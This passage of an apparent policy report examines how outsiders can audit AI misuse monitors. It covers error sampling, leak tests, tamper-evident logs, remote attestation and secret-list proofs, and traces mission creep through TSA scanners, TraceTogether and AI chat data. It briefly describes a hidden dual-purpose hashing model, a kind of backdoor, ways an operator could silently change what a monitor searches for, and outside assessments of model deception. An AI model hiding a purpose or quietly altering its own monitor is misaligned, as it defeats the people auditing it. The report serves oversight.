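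If the provider asks users for permission to review their conversations, its estimate of how many flags are wrong can be badly skewed. Offenders have an obvious reason to refuse, and so do innocent people with embarrassing conversations. Suppose the provider asks 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users, 400 agree, and reviewers find that 390 of them are innocent. The flags were wrong for 97.5% of those who agreed, but the share for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 39%, if the 600 who refused were all offenders, to 99%, if they were all innocent.

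Cleared staff can read the whole sample, so users' refusals don't distort the result, but more strangers see private conversations without the users' agreement. A bank that keeps its own records may allow only its own employees to look, and those employees have a reason to call a flag false if it would embarrass the bank.

Reviewers may also trust the software too much, as the reviewer at Google may have done with the father's photos. The auditor can mix unflagged conversations with the flagged ones without telling the reviewers which are which. If the reviewers find misuse in many of the unflagged conversations, either the monitor is missing a lot or the reviewers are too suspicious. A second group of reviewers can help decide which.

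Part of this work may not need human readers. Bluemke and colleagues describe a project by Twitter, Microsoft and three governments that planned to let outside researchers audit the companies' recommendation systems through privacy-preserving software. An auditor could similarly have a second model check the flags inside an enclave, though this would miss errors that both models make.

### Looking for leaks

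An easy way to check whether content leaves the system is to plant an invented client name in a test conversation and then search for that name in everything the provider's staff can see. The conversation can also include a new email address, and if a message later arrives there, someone has read the conversation. These tests catch careless leaks, but not an employee who deliberately copies one customer's records.

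Access logs are meant to catch that employee, so the employee must not be able to edit them. A hash tree makes any edit visible. Suppose a log has four entries, one of which records that reviewer 7 opened a case at 2 p.m. The system hashes each entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and then hashes the two results together to produce a final hash called the root. If reviewer 7 later deletes the entry, a root recomputed from the log will no longer match the original.

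*VeriX-Anon* (2026) proposes a way to check data that a cloud company has anonymized. It uses a hash tree to detect whether the company has altered the data's structure. According to the paper, this check has no false positives or false negatives for that kind of tampering. If a hash tree is used to protect a log, the auditor also has to receive each new root of the tree promptly. Otherwise, an operator who controls both the log and the root can change the log and recompute the root to match.

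Even a perfect log records only the accesses that go through it. A reviewer can photograph the screen, and an engineer may be able to copy a prompt before the system encrypts it.

Customers who hold their own keys can keep an independent record of each key's use. Anthropic says that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets them store the data under their own audit logging. If a bank's key service logs every use of a key, the bank can compare the log with what the monitor is supposed to do. If the monitor should open the records once an hour but the log shows 30 uses in a day, the bank can ask about the six extra uses.

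*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes a more ambitious approach, in which a device hashes the traffic into and out of a group of AI computers. The operator could keep a table of the inputs, outputs and hashes. A verifier can then pick one hash, repeat the computation behind it and check whether the result matches. The less traffic each hash covers, the less the verifier has to recompute, but the more hashes the operator has to store. Hashing every small packet separately would mean storing a huge number of hashes, while checking a single hash for a whole month would mean repeating a month of computation.

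A verifier could repeat a misuse monitor's work on the same inputs to check that each outgoing message was a label and not a transcript. Someone would have to keep those inputs, which conflicts with deleting conversations quickly.

### Identifying the running program

In the earlier example, the security firm's key service released the key to its records only after the processor had identified the software in the enclave. This check is called remote attestation. In more detail, it works like this when the firm relies on an auditor to approve the software:

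1. **Approval.** The auditor reads the monitor's source code, turns it into a runnable program and computes the program's hash, which begins with 7c3e.
2. **The chip's key.** The chipmaker has given the processor a secret signing key. It also publishes what other people need to check the signatures.
3. **Measurement.** When the provider starts the enclave, the processor computes a hash of the program it loads.
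4. **Challenge.** The firm's key service sends a random number. This prevents the provider from answering with an old statement.
5. **Signature.** The processor signs a statement that contains the program's hash, the random number, the version of the processor's own security software and a new public key for the enclave.
6. **Comparison.** The key service checks the signature, rejects processors with known security flaws and compares the hash with the approved one.
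7. **Release.** If everything matches, the key service encrypts the key to the firm's records with the enclave's public key, so only that enclave can use it.

If an engineer lowers the program's alarm threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, the key service will detect the change only if the processor's hash includes the threshold. If the program loads its settings from a separate file after it starts, the hash will be the same whatever the file contains. The auditor therefore has to make sure the hash covers the program, the classifier, the written policy and the settings.

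Attestation also doesn't cover programs outside the enclave, such as a second monitor on the provider's ordinary computers. And an attacker who extracts a processor's signing key, as TEE.fail made possible, could sign a false statement. Multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result from data that none of them can read alone, would remove the need to trust one chipmaker. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (2025), a dissertation, uses this method alongside enclaves. But multi-party computation requires a lot of communication between the parties and is probably too slow for monitoring every request.

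Approving a program is of limited use if an intruder can replace it. For example, Roth told the Senate that the TSA had a central system for managing its airport screening equipment, including body scanners, that could install software and change settings remotely. The system's servers had unpatched software, and the TSA had supervised its contractors poorly. The agency had to disconnect the servers from the network.

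Attestation doesn't show that the program's rules are fair. If the approved policy treated every conversation about a labor strike as a security threat, attestation would still confirm that the monitor was applying it. Bluemke and colleagues suggest a trusted registry of models, audits and findings. A customer could then look up what an auditor had found wrong with a version of the monitor before accepting it.

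### Checking a secret list

Some rules can't be public. An organization that collects fingerprints of child sexual abuse images can't publish the images, and publishing the fingerprints would let offenders test which of their images would go undetected. But users who can't see the fingerprints can't tell whether someone has added one for a political cartoon. This was one of the main objections to Apple's photo-matching system.

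Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, separate trust in the list from trust in the software that uses it. They present cryptographic methods that let a service do three things without publishing the list:

- prove that outside groups approved the list
- prove that a particular lawful image isn't on it
- ensure that users eventually learn about false matches

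A proof of approval can work roughly as follows. Child-safety organizations in two countries each examine the list and sign it. The service publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the contents of the list without revealing them. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which anyone can check. The proof shows that both organizations signed the committed list and reveals nothing else about it. If the service adds a cartoon, it cannot produce a valid proof for the new list unless both organizations sign it.

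Suppose the secret list contains the fingerprints 12, 31, 58 and 90, sorted in that order, and a newspaper wants to know whether its cartoon, with fingerprint 40, is on it. The service could show that 31 and 58 are neighbors in the committed list, so 40 cannot be on it. A zero-knowledge proof can establish the same thing without revealing 31 or 58.

How far a signature can be trusted depends on how careful and independent the signing group is. If one government controls both organizations, the proof will be valid even if the list is full of cartoons. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the software.

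These methods fit AI conversations less well, because most of the rules aren't lists. Outside groups could sign a written policy or a classifier, and the provider could prove that it uses the signed version. But the groups couldn't tell what a classifier will flag by looking at the millions of numbers inside it, the way a person can look at an image and decide whether it belongs on a list, so they would have to rely on test results. Telling users about false matches would transfer more easily, since the provider would only have to eventually admit its mistakes to the people they affected.

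### What the public learned about the scanners

DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015) is a short public summary. It omits the number of tests, the names of the airports and the results, which the inspector general's office shared with the department, the TSA and committees in Congress. Some of this secrecy is justified because detailed results could help an attacker, but an overall detection rate for machines that the TSA has since improved would help much less.

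In September 2015, Roth told Congress he hoped the days of the TSA "sweeping its problems under the rug" were ending. By June 2016, the TSA had taken or planned 22 major corrective actions, and Roth was satisfied with its response even though 21 of the 22 remained open. A confidential audit can evidently lead to changes if people with power over the agency see it. But public embarrassment may also have contributed, because ABC News had published the failure rate three months before the summary came out.

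DHS OIG (2017) summarized a further round of tests, which again found weaknesses in the officers' work, the equipment and the procedures. The details were again secret, and some again leaked. In November 2017 ABC News cited a source familiar with the classified report, who said that screening had failed more than half the time and that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark." That would be better than in 2015 but still poor. However, the public knows these rates only from leaks and can't tell whether the two rounds of tests were equally hard.

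Documents about the software were also hard to get. EPIC requested the TSA's specifications and test results under the Freedom of Information Act in June and October 2010. The agency missed its deadlines and produced nothing. After EPIC sued in February 2011, the TSA released two sets of documents, but the case was still going in April 2013, when EPIC filed an appeal. Documents from an earlier lawsuit had shown that the scanners were designed to be able to store images, which EPIC said contradicted the agency's statements.

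EPIC could at least sue for the records because the TSA is a government agency. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, so outsiders depend on what the companies volunteer, what customers write into contracts and what regulators demand.

### What AI providers publish

The EU's Digital Services Act, which also covers how online services moderate content, sets the most detailed requirements for routine reporting. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains the figures the company publishes in standard spreadsheets. These figures cover EU users of ChatGPT, its search feature, the catalog of custom GPTs, OpenAI's developer forum and the first version of its video generator, Sora, but the API isn't listed.

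The spreadsheets divide OpenAI's actions by type of violation, method of detection and type of restriction. This makes it easier to compare companies, but the counting rules can mislead a casual reader:

- One piece of content counts more than once if OpenAI both removes it and closes the account.
- A warning to a user counts as a suspension of the service.
- A complaint stays in the category that the complainant chose, even if OpenAI finds a different violation or none.
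- The median response time for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many cases each one has. If 1,000 cases in one subcategory had a median of 1 hour and two cases in another had a median of 99 hours, the category's median would be 50 hours.

OpenAI is open about these rules, and some of them come from the EU's template. The larger problem is that the template mainly counts actions. If someone at OpenAI reads a flagged conversation, finds nothing wrong and closes it, the user has lost some privacy but there is no action to count. The spreadsheets also can't include misuse that OpenAI never noticed.

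The law calls for companies to report indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rates. OpenAI mentions human oversight and safeguards against mistakes in its cover letter but gives no error rate there, leaving the figures to the spreadsheets. Readers should check how a company calculated any error rate it reports. For example, a rate based on successful appeals would omit mistakes affecting people who didn't appeal, including those who never knew they had been flagged.

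OpenAI's transparency page also gives counts of government requests, including 146 for users' content in the first half of 2026. The counts are useful for judging how often governments ask for conversations, but not for judging the monitor.

#### Outside audits of the 2026 designs

No independent audit of Private Safety Processing or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards seems to be public. Independent auditors have evaluated the infrastructure behind OpenAI's API and business products against industry security standards. Such an audit can be good evidence that a company restricts access to its databases, but it doesn't measure how many attacks a classifier misses or how many innocent customers it flags.

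In November 2026 OpenAI announced a program that comes closer. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend, not whether users misuse it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior by models. That description doesn't include misuse by customers.

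The assessors also have less access than promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because the four organizations are credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. The same arrangement would suit a misuse monitor. An assessor working inside the company could plant test cases, check the access logs and ask the reason for any change to the approved program.

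Meta has already let an outside security company, Trail of Bits, review the design of a comparable system, Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp in enclaves. Trail of Bits published a full report, and *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* discusses one of the flaws it found. Users' devices encrypt their requests with a key that Meta's server supplies. A malicious server could have given each user a different key and then used the keys to identify users, whose identities the system was supposed to hide. Apple avoids this problem in its own system by publishing the keys in a public log, where anyone can check whether all users get the same ones.

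A customer probably would not have found that flaw by reading Meta's description of the system. Banks and other large customers now deciding whether to adopt the OpenAI or Anthropic designs have enough bargaining power to ask for a similar review and the right to have it published.

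## Stopping the system from being used for other purposes

An auditor can confirm what a monitoring system does now, but its operator may later want to use it for something else. Mission creep occurs when a system or its data comes to be used for purposes other than those that justified it. It has four main forms.

| Form | What it could look like at an airport | What it could look like in an AI monitor |
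|---|---|---|
| More people screened | Every passenger goes through the scanner instead of a selected few | Monitoring spreads from the most capable models to all of them |
| More things searched for | Officers look for cash as well as weapons | The software looks for insults to politicians as well as bomb-making |
| More uses of the data | Passengers' scans become training material | Flagged conversations become training data for the next model |
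| More recipients | Immigration agents get the passenger list | Employers or insurers get the flags |

Screening more people for the same threat doesn't change the purpose, so it isn't always function creep. But it can remove the original justification, for example if an agency defended an intrusive search by saying only a few people would have to undergo it.

### How scanners spread to every passenger

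The TSA first used body scanners for secondary screening, on selected passengers who had already walked through a metal detector. In 2009 it tried them at a few airports as the first check for everyone, and early in 2010 it decided to do this everywhere. By the end of that year it had 486 scanners at 78 airports. *Electronic Privacy Information, et al v. DHS, et al* (2011), a federal appeals court opinion by Judge Douglas Ginsburg, gives this history.

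The TSA had a good reason to expand. On Christmas Day 2009 a man tried to blow up a flight to Detroit with explosives in his underwear, and a metal detector can't find explosives like those. The purpose also stayed the same. The problem was that nobody outside the agency had a say. More than 30 organizations had asked for a public comment period in May 2009, and the TSA ignored that request in its reply.

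In July 2011 the court ruled that the TSA should have asked for public comments first. It rejected the privacy claims, and it let the scanners keep running because stopping them would have disrupted security. According to EPIC, which brought the case, the TSA proposed a rule in March 2013 and issued the final one in March 2016. The public process ended about six years after the decision it was supposed to inform. In the meantime, the TSA had claimed the authority to deny passengers a pat-down instead of a scan, an option the court had described as open to everyone.

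### Cash as well as weapons

In 2009 the ACLU sued after TSA officers in St. Louis detained and questioned a traveler for carrying about $4,700 in cash, which posed no danger to the plane. That fall the TSA told its officers not to screen for evidence of crimes unrelated to transportation security, and the ACLU dropped the suit.

The agency corrected itself within months, but only through an internal instruction. In 2020 the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, filed another suit alleging that officers were still holding travelers who carried large sums. An officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb sees everything else in it, so the limit depends on officers ignoring what they aren't supposed to look for. The same problem applies to software that reads whole conversations to find weapons work, because it also processes everything else in them.

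### Images that someone could store, and images that someone did

EPIC's evidence that the airport scanners could store images came from the TSA's purchase specifications, which EPIC published in January 2010. In *Preliminary Analysis*, Rotenberg, Verdi and McCall (2010) pointed out that the TSA had required a test mode that could store and export images, as well as USB and network connections and ten selectable levels of privacy. "Level Z" users could turn off the image filters and export the raw images.

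The TSA's acting head replied in a letter to Congress that the agency needed stored images only for testing, training and evaluation in its laboratories, and that storage stayed off at airports (TSA, 2010). The specifications also banned storage during normal screening. The letter listed 45 Level Z users, 26 of whom were technicians from the manufacturers.

Both accounts can be true, and no case of a TSA officer keeping a passenger's image seems to have come to light. Still, someone with the right access could have undone the protection on the existing machines. The appeals court did not consider such an ability enough to support EPIC's claim under the Privacy Act. EPIC had argued that the TSA could link images to passengers' names, but Ginsburg wrote that EPIC had given no reason to believe the agency had done so. Designers shouldn't wait for evidence of misuse as a court can, because leaving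 out a storage function is much easier than proving later that nobody used it.

The US Marshals Service, which guards federal courthouses, did keep images, storing 35,314 of them on a scanner in Orlando, Florida, according to CBS News' *Feds Found Storing Checkpoint Body Scan Images*. The scanner was made by Brijot and belonged to a different department from the TSA's airport scanners, which came from other manufacturers. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *LIEBERMAN, COLLINS QUESTION WHY SCANNED BODY IMAGES WERE STORED BY U.S. MARSHALS* (2010), six senators noted that the images dated from February to July 2010 and quoted a Marshals supervisor who had said that they "are not saved for any specific purpose."

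Gizmodo's *One Hundred Naked Citizens* soon used the images in a way nobody had planned, publishing 100 of them after a Freedom of Information Act request. The Marshals had also tested a scanner at a Washington courthouse and returned it to the manufacturer, apparently with its images still on it. Neither transfer of images would have been possible if the machines had deleted each image after use.

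A better-known story is much weaker evidence. In early 2010 the Indian actor Shah Rukh Khan said on a BBC talk show that staff at Heathrow had printed his scan and that he had autographed it. The ACLU repeated this as fact. The airport's operator told NDTV that the scanners couldn't print or store images. It added that they had been in use for only four days before the recording and only for departing passengers, so he had probably never been through one. *Bollywood Confidential* (Blogger Bob, 2010) treated the story as a joke, which seems the most likely explanation.

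### Passenger lists for immigration agents

Airlines give the TSA passengers' names and birth dates to check against security watchlists. The 2008 rule behind this program, Secure Flight, concerns aviation safety. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, is part of the same department as the TSA. But ICE had historically not used domestic travel data, according to a court complaint by the watchdog group American Oversight (2026).

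That changed in March 2025. The TSA and ICE signed a formal agreement in May, which the public didn't see until American Oversight obtained it through a lawsuit in July 2026. Reuters' *ICE arrested more than 800 people after tips from US airport security* (2026) reports that the TSA had given ICE records on more than 31,000 travelers through February 2026. The arrests amount to about one for every 40 of those travelers, though Reuters couldn't determine how many took place inside airports.

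The search also widened. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project describes the early practice as matching passengers against a list of people with final deportation orders. *Federal immigration authorities targeting airports for arrests* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by July 2026, ICE was also arresting people at airports for overstaying their visas. An immigration lawyer told ABC that some of those detained had valid work permits and no criminal record. *ICE airport arrests spark outrage during busy holiday travel week* (Tubman, 2026) reports that by late November, state officials, immigration lawyers and airline workers were protesting arrests at the gate.

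Passengers had to supply their details to board a plane, under a rule about aviation safety, and the government now uses those details to enforce immigration law. This is mission creep even if one supports the resulting arrests. The Department of Homeland Security argues that people who are in the country illegally shouldn't be able to fly around it. ICE could also already arrest people with deportation orders or expired status, but that doesn't settle whether it may use this data to find them.

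Oversight didn't work well either. In January 2026 the TSA's acting head told a House committee, "We don't send the information to ICE." States Newsroom's *TSA shares passengers’ personal information with immigration enforcement, documents show* (2026) reports that the agreement contradicts this. The TSA cited the 2008 rule as its authority, so it didn't need a new law. The agreement continues until officials terminate it, with a review every five years.

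In August, Ramirez, Tlaib and other members of Congress (2026) asked the agencies whether ICE requests records on particular people or the TSA sends them in bulk. A bulk transfer exposes everyone on the list, rather than only the suspect ICE is asking about. Rep. Rashida Tlaib has introduced a bill that would ban the sharing (Rep. Tlaib's office, *Rep. Tlaib introduces bill to stop data sharing between TSA and ICE*, 2026).

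This program used nothing from the body scanners at the same checkpoints. ICE may not have wanted the images, but it couldn't have obtained them anyway, because the TSA didn't keep any.

### Contact tracing in Singapore

In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app and wearable token that recorded which users had been near each other, so that health officials could warn people exposed to COVID-19. A minister said the data was purely for contact tracing. In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents were using TraceTogether, the government told Parliament that the police could demand the data under the criminal procedure code and had already done so in a murder case.

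The police already had this power under the code when the minister made his promise, but he said he hadn't thought of the code at the time. In February, Parliament limited police access to investigations of seven categories of serious crime, which was narrower than the code allowed but broader than what people had heard when they signed up. A provider can make the same mistake if it promises that only its safety team will use its monitoring records before asking its lawyers who else could demand them.

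### A limit that held in Germany

Since 2005 Germany has charged trucks a toll on its motorways, using devices in the trucks and cameras above the road. The system can show which trucks passed a given point and when, so the police soon wanted the data. The toll law allows the data to be used only for tolls, and lawmakers tightened the law before the launch to rule out seizure of the data under other laws.

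Between 2008 and 2013, a truck driver shot at hundreds of vehicles on German motorways and badly injured a woman. Toll records might have shown which trucks had been near several of the shootings, but German law barred the police from using them. The police instead set up their own license-plate readers on some stretches of road and arrested him in June 2013. The head of the federal criminal police wanted the law changed, but it stayed in place.

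The German limit probably held because the law dealt with police access explicitly and in advance. The American rule left officials room to interpret it. But the German limit may have delayed the driver's capture, because the police couldn't use the toll data. Anyone who wants a firm limit on an AI monitor should expect a case like this and decide beforehand whether the limit should still apply.

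### What has happened to AI conversations

#### The order to keep deleted chats

In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep deleted ChatGPT logs for The New York Times's copyright suit. The Times and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The order covered most consumer accounts and API customers without a zero-data-retention agreement.

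OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already preserved. In November the judge ordered it to give the publishers' side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026.

Someone who had asked ChatGPT about a divorce and then deleted the chat had nothing to do with the dispute. For that user, the effect was the same as mission creep, because a private conversation now served a new purpose and might have new readers. OpenAI fought the order, which was unusually broad. But such an order was foreseeable, because American companies generally have to preserve evidence when someone sues them. A provider that promises to delete chats within 30 days should tell users that a court can require it to keep them longer.

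Litigants in smaller civil cases can also obtain users' conversations. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a page for lawyers who want user data for a civil case. The company says it will notify users before disclosing anything, where notice is legally possible and appropriate.

#### Government requests

OpenAI received 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, not counting national security requests. Non-content requests cover information such as a user's name, email address and payments, while content requests cover the user's conversations.

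| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Content requests to OpenAI rose elevenfold in a year and a half. Some of this growth must come from ChatGPT having more users, and some probably from police learning that chats can be evidence. The numbers are still small for a service with more than 900 million users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, affecting 84 accounts. It disclosed data for only one of the ten emergency requests.

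Any company that stores messages gets government requests for data, so they aren't mission creep either. OpenAI's policy is to disclose data to governments only under valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Requests can also extend how long a company keeps data. Anthropic explains that a US agency can ask a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days while the agency gets the legal papers, three times as long as Anthropic's 30-day rule.

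Police usually have to name an account when they demand user data, but a monitor's flags could let them ask for every account in a particular city flagged for "weapons, high". Police have already served Google with warrants to identify everyone who searched for a certain address, and in 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court let prosecutors use evidence from one. A provider can reduce this risk by deleting old flags and by not storing them in a form that is easy to search by place or subject.

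#### Contractors who read chats

In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a September article for 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's answers. OpenAI uses the ratings to improve the answers, for example by making the chatbot flatter users less. Cox drew on leaked internal documents and on prompts that 404 Media had seen. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

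*OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026), which relays 404 Media's findings, adds that reviewers allegedly get a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, possibly including location. It says the project is separate from the teams that look for threats of harm, and that users can opt out of having their conversations used to improve models.

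This program is therefore separate from misuse monitoring. If OpenAI sent conversations to the contractors because the monitor had flagged them, monitoring would be serving a new purpose. But the project shows that a promise about one program can mean little for a user's overall privacy. A user who hears that safety staff see only a category and a severity may conclude that nobody reads their chats, while a contractor in another program is reading one in full. Providers should list on one page all the ways a person can see a user's conversation.

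#### More models under monitoring

Anthropic's list of models with mandatory 30-day retention grew from two in June 2026 to four in August and six in November. This puts more conversations under monitoring, but for the same purpose. Anthropic had said it might add models, and it publishes the list with the date of each addition, so it has been much more open than the TSA was in 2010.

The criterion is a bigger concern than the number of models. Anthropic applies the rule to models that are a substantial step up from earlier generations, so if models keep improving, most new flagship models will probably qualify. The June models remain on the list even though more capable ones now exist, and Anthropic hasn't set a date for removing them. Without such dates, the rule could gradually expand from a few exceptional models to nearly all of them.

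### Changing the search behind the same flag

A generic flag limits what staff see but doesn't restrict what the software searches for. On an airport body scanner, the box on the outline looks the same whether the software is searching for explosives or bundles of cash.

*Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance (2022)* defines an image-scanning system by its fingerprint function, distance measure, threshold and list of forbidden fingerprints. Adding a political cartoon's fingerprint to the list changes what the system searches for but leaves the other three parts the same, so an auditor who examined only the program would not detect the change.

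Checking the list isn't always enough either. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, trained a fingerprinting model to recognize copies of known images, as intended, and also to secretly recognize the face of one chosen person. The model didn't work as a general face recognition tool, which helps to hide the second purpose. The operator could turn on the face search by adding to the list a single image that looked illegal. Child-safety groups reviewing the list could approve that image in good faith. To catch this, an auditor would have to know how the model was trained.

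An operator can repurpose a language model monitor without any such trick, by editing its written policy. Suppose the policy for "harassment, high" covers threats against a person, and the operator adds a sentence about "coordinated attacks on a company's reputation." The label stays the same, but the monitor may now flag people who organize a boycott. If the category used to raise 2,000 flags a week and the new sentence adds 40, nobody is likely to notice the 2% increase.

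Remote attestation can show that the monitor's policy has changed, if the hash covers the policy, but someone still has to read the new wording and object. Auditors can also plant harmless conversations that should never be flagged, such as one in which a worker asks how to form a union or a journalist asks how to protect a source. If the monitor starts flagging one of these after an update, the auditors can ask why.

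### What it takes to undo each safeguard

Every safeguard against mission creep can fail, but some are much harder to undo than others. Some also protect only existing data or only data collected later.

| Safeguard | What it takes to undo it | What happens to data already collected |
|---|---|---|
| Policy promise | The provider rewrites a page | The new policy may apply to it |
| Contract | The customer agrees to new terms, or the provider breaks the old ones | The old terms protect it if the contract says so |
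| Statute | Lawmakers vote, or officials find a looser reading | The law protects it until then |
| Deletion | The provider or a court stops it | Whatever is already gone stays gone |
| Design that can't produce the data | Engineers rebuild the system | There is nothing to collect |

Policy promises are the weakest safeguard, as Singapore's showed. They still have some value, because a company that breaks a clear public promise can face bad publicity and, in the US, action by the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving consumers.

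A contract is stronger if the customer can afford to enforce it. A bank can negotiate a clause that lets the provider use flags only to stop misuse, while an individual user accepts standard terms, which the provider can usually change with notice. A contract also protects only its parties. The agreement between the TSA and ICE has rules for handling passengers' data, but the passengers are not parties to it.

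The German toll law named the uses it excluded, and that restriction lasted. The 2012 law that requires the generic outline has also lasted, perhaps because violations would be visible at every checkpoint. Secure Flight was governed by a regulation, which the government's lawyers could interpret broadly and in private.

Deleting old data protects it well from being used for other purposes, but gives almost no protection to data collected later. When a New York judge ordered OpenAI to preserve users' chats in 2025, the company couldn't recover those it had already erased, but it had to keep new ones.

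A system that can't produce user data protects users from almost everyone, including its operator. In 2016 a federal grand jury subpoenaed the company behind the messaging app Signal for information on two phone numbers. The company could provide only the date one account was created and the date it last connected, because it had nothing else. Even so, a government can push a company to abandon such a system. In 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for online backups to new users in the UK after the British government demanded access. Users at least found out about that change, but they might not have learned of a reworded internal policy.

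A misuse monitor can't rely on this kind of design alone, because it has to read conversations and compare them over several weeks. Design can still prevent the monitor's software from sending out anything except a short label. Deletion limits how much text is available at any time, and a contract or statute limits what anyone may do with the text that remains. Ordinary consumers have no power to negotiate a contract, so their legal protection would have to come from a statute.

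### A checklist against mission creep

1. **Published categories.** The provider lists everything the monitor searches for, in enough detail that a user could tell whether a boycott counts as harassment. If publishing the full policy would help attackers, an outside auditor gets it and confirms that the public description is accurate.
2. **Notice of changes.** Users hear about a new category, use or recipient at least 30 days before it starts. In an emergency, such as a new kind of attack, the provider can act at once but has to announce the change within a week. Searching text that it collected before the change needs separate approval.
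3. **Expiry dates.** Every category, covered model and sharing agreement ends after a year unless someone renews it. Whoever asks for the renewal has to show how many flags were right and what they prevented. This reverses the default in the TSA's agreement with ICE, which continues if nobody does anything.
4. **Separate storage.** Monitoring records stay apart from the data that the provider uses for training, advertising or product research, under different keys. Moving a conversation from one store to the other then takes a deliberate step, which appears in the access log.
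5. **Outside approval.** Someone who doesn't work for the provider has to sign any new category, use or recipient before it takes effect. Where customers hold the keys, their key service can refuse to open the records for an unsigned version. Court orders and other legal demands can't wait for this approval, so the provider should challenge those that are too broad, tell the affected users when the law allows it, and publish the number it receives.
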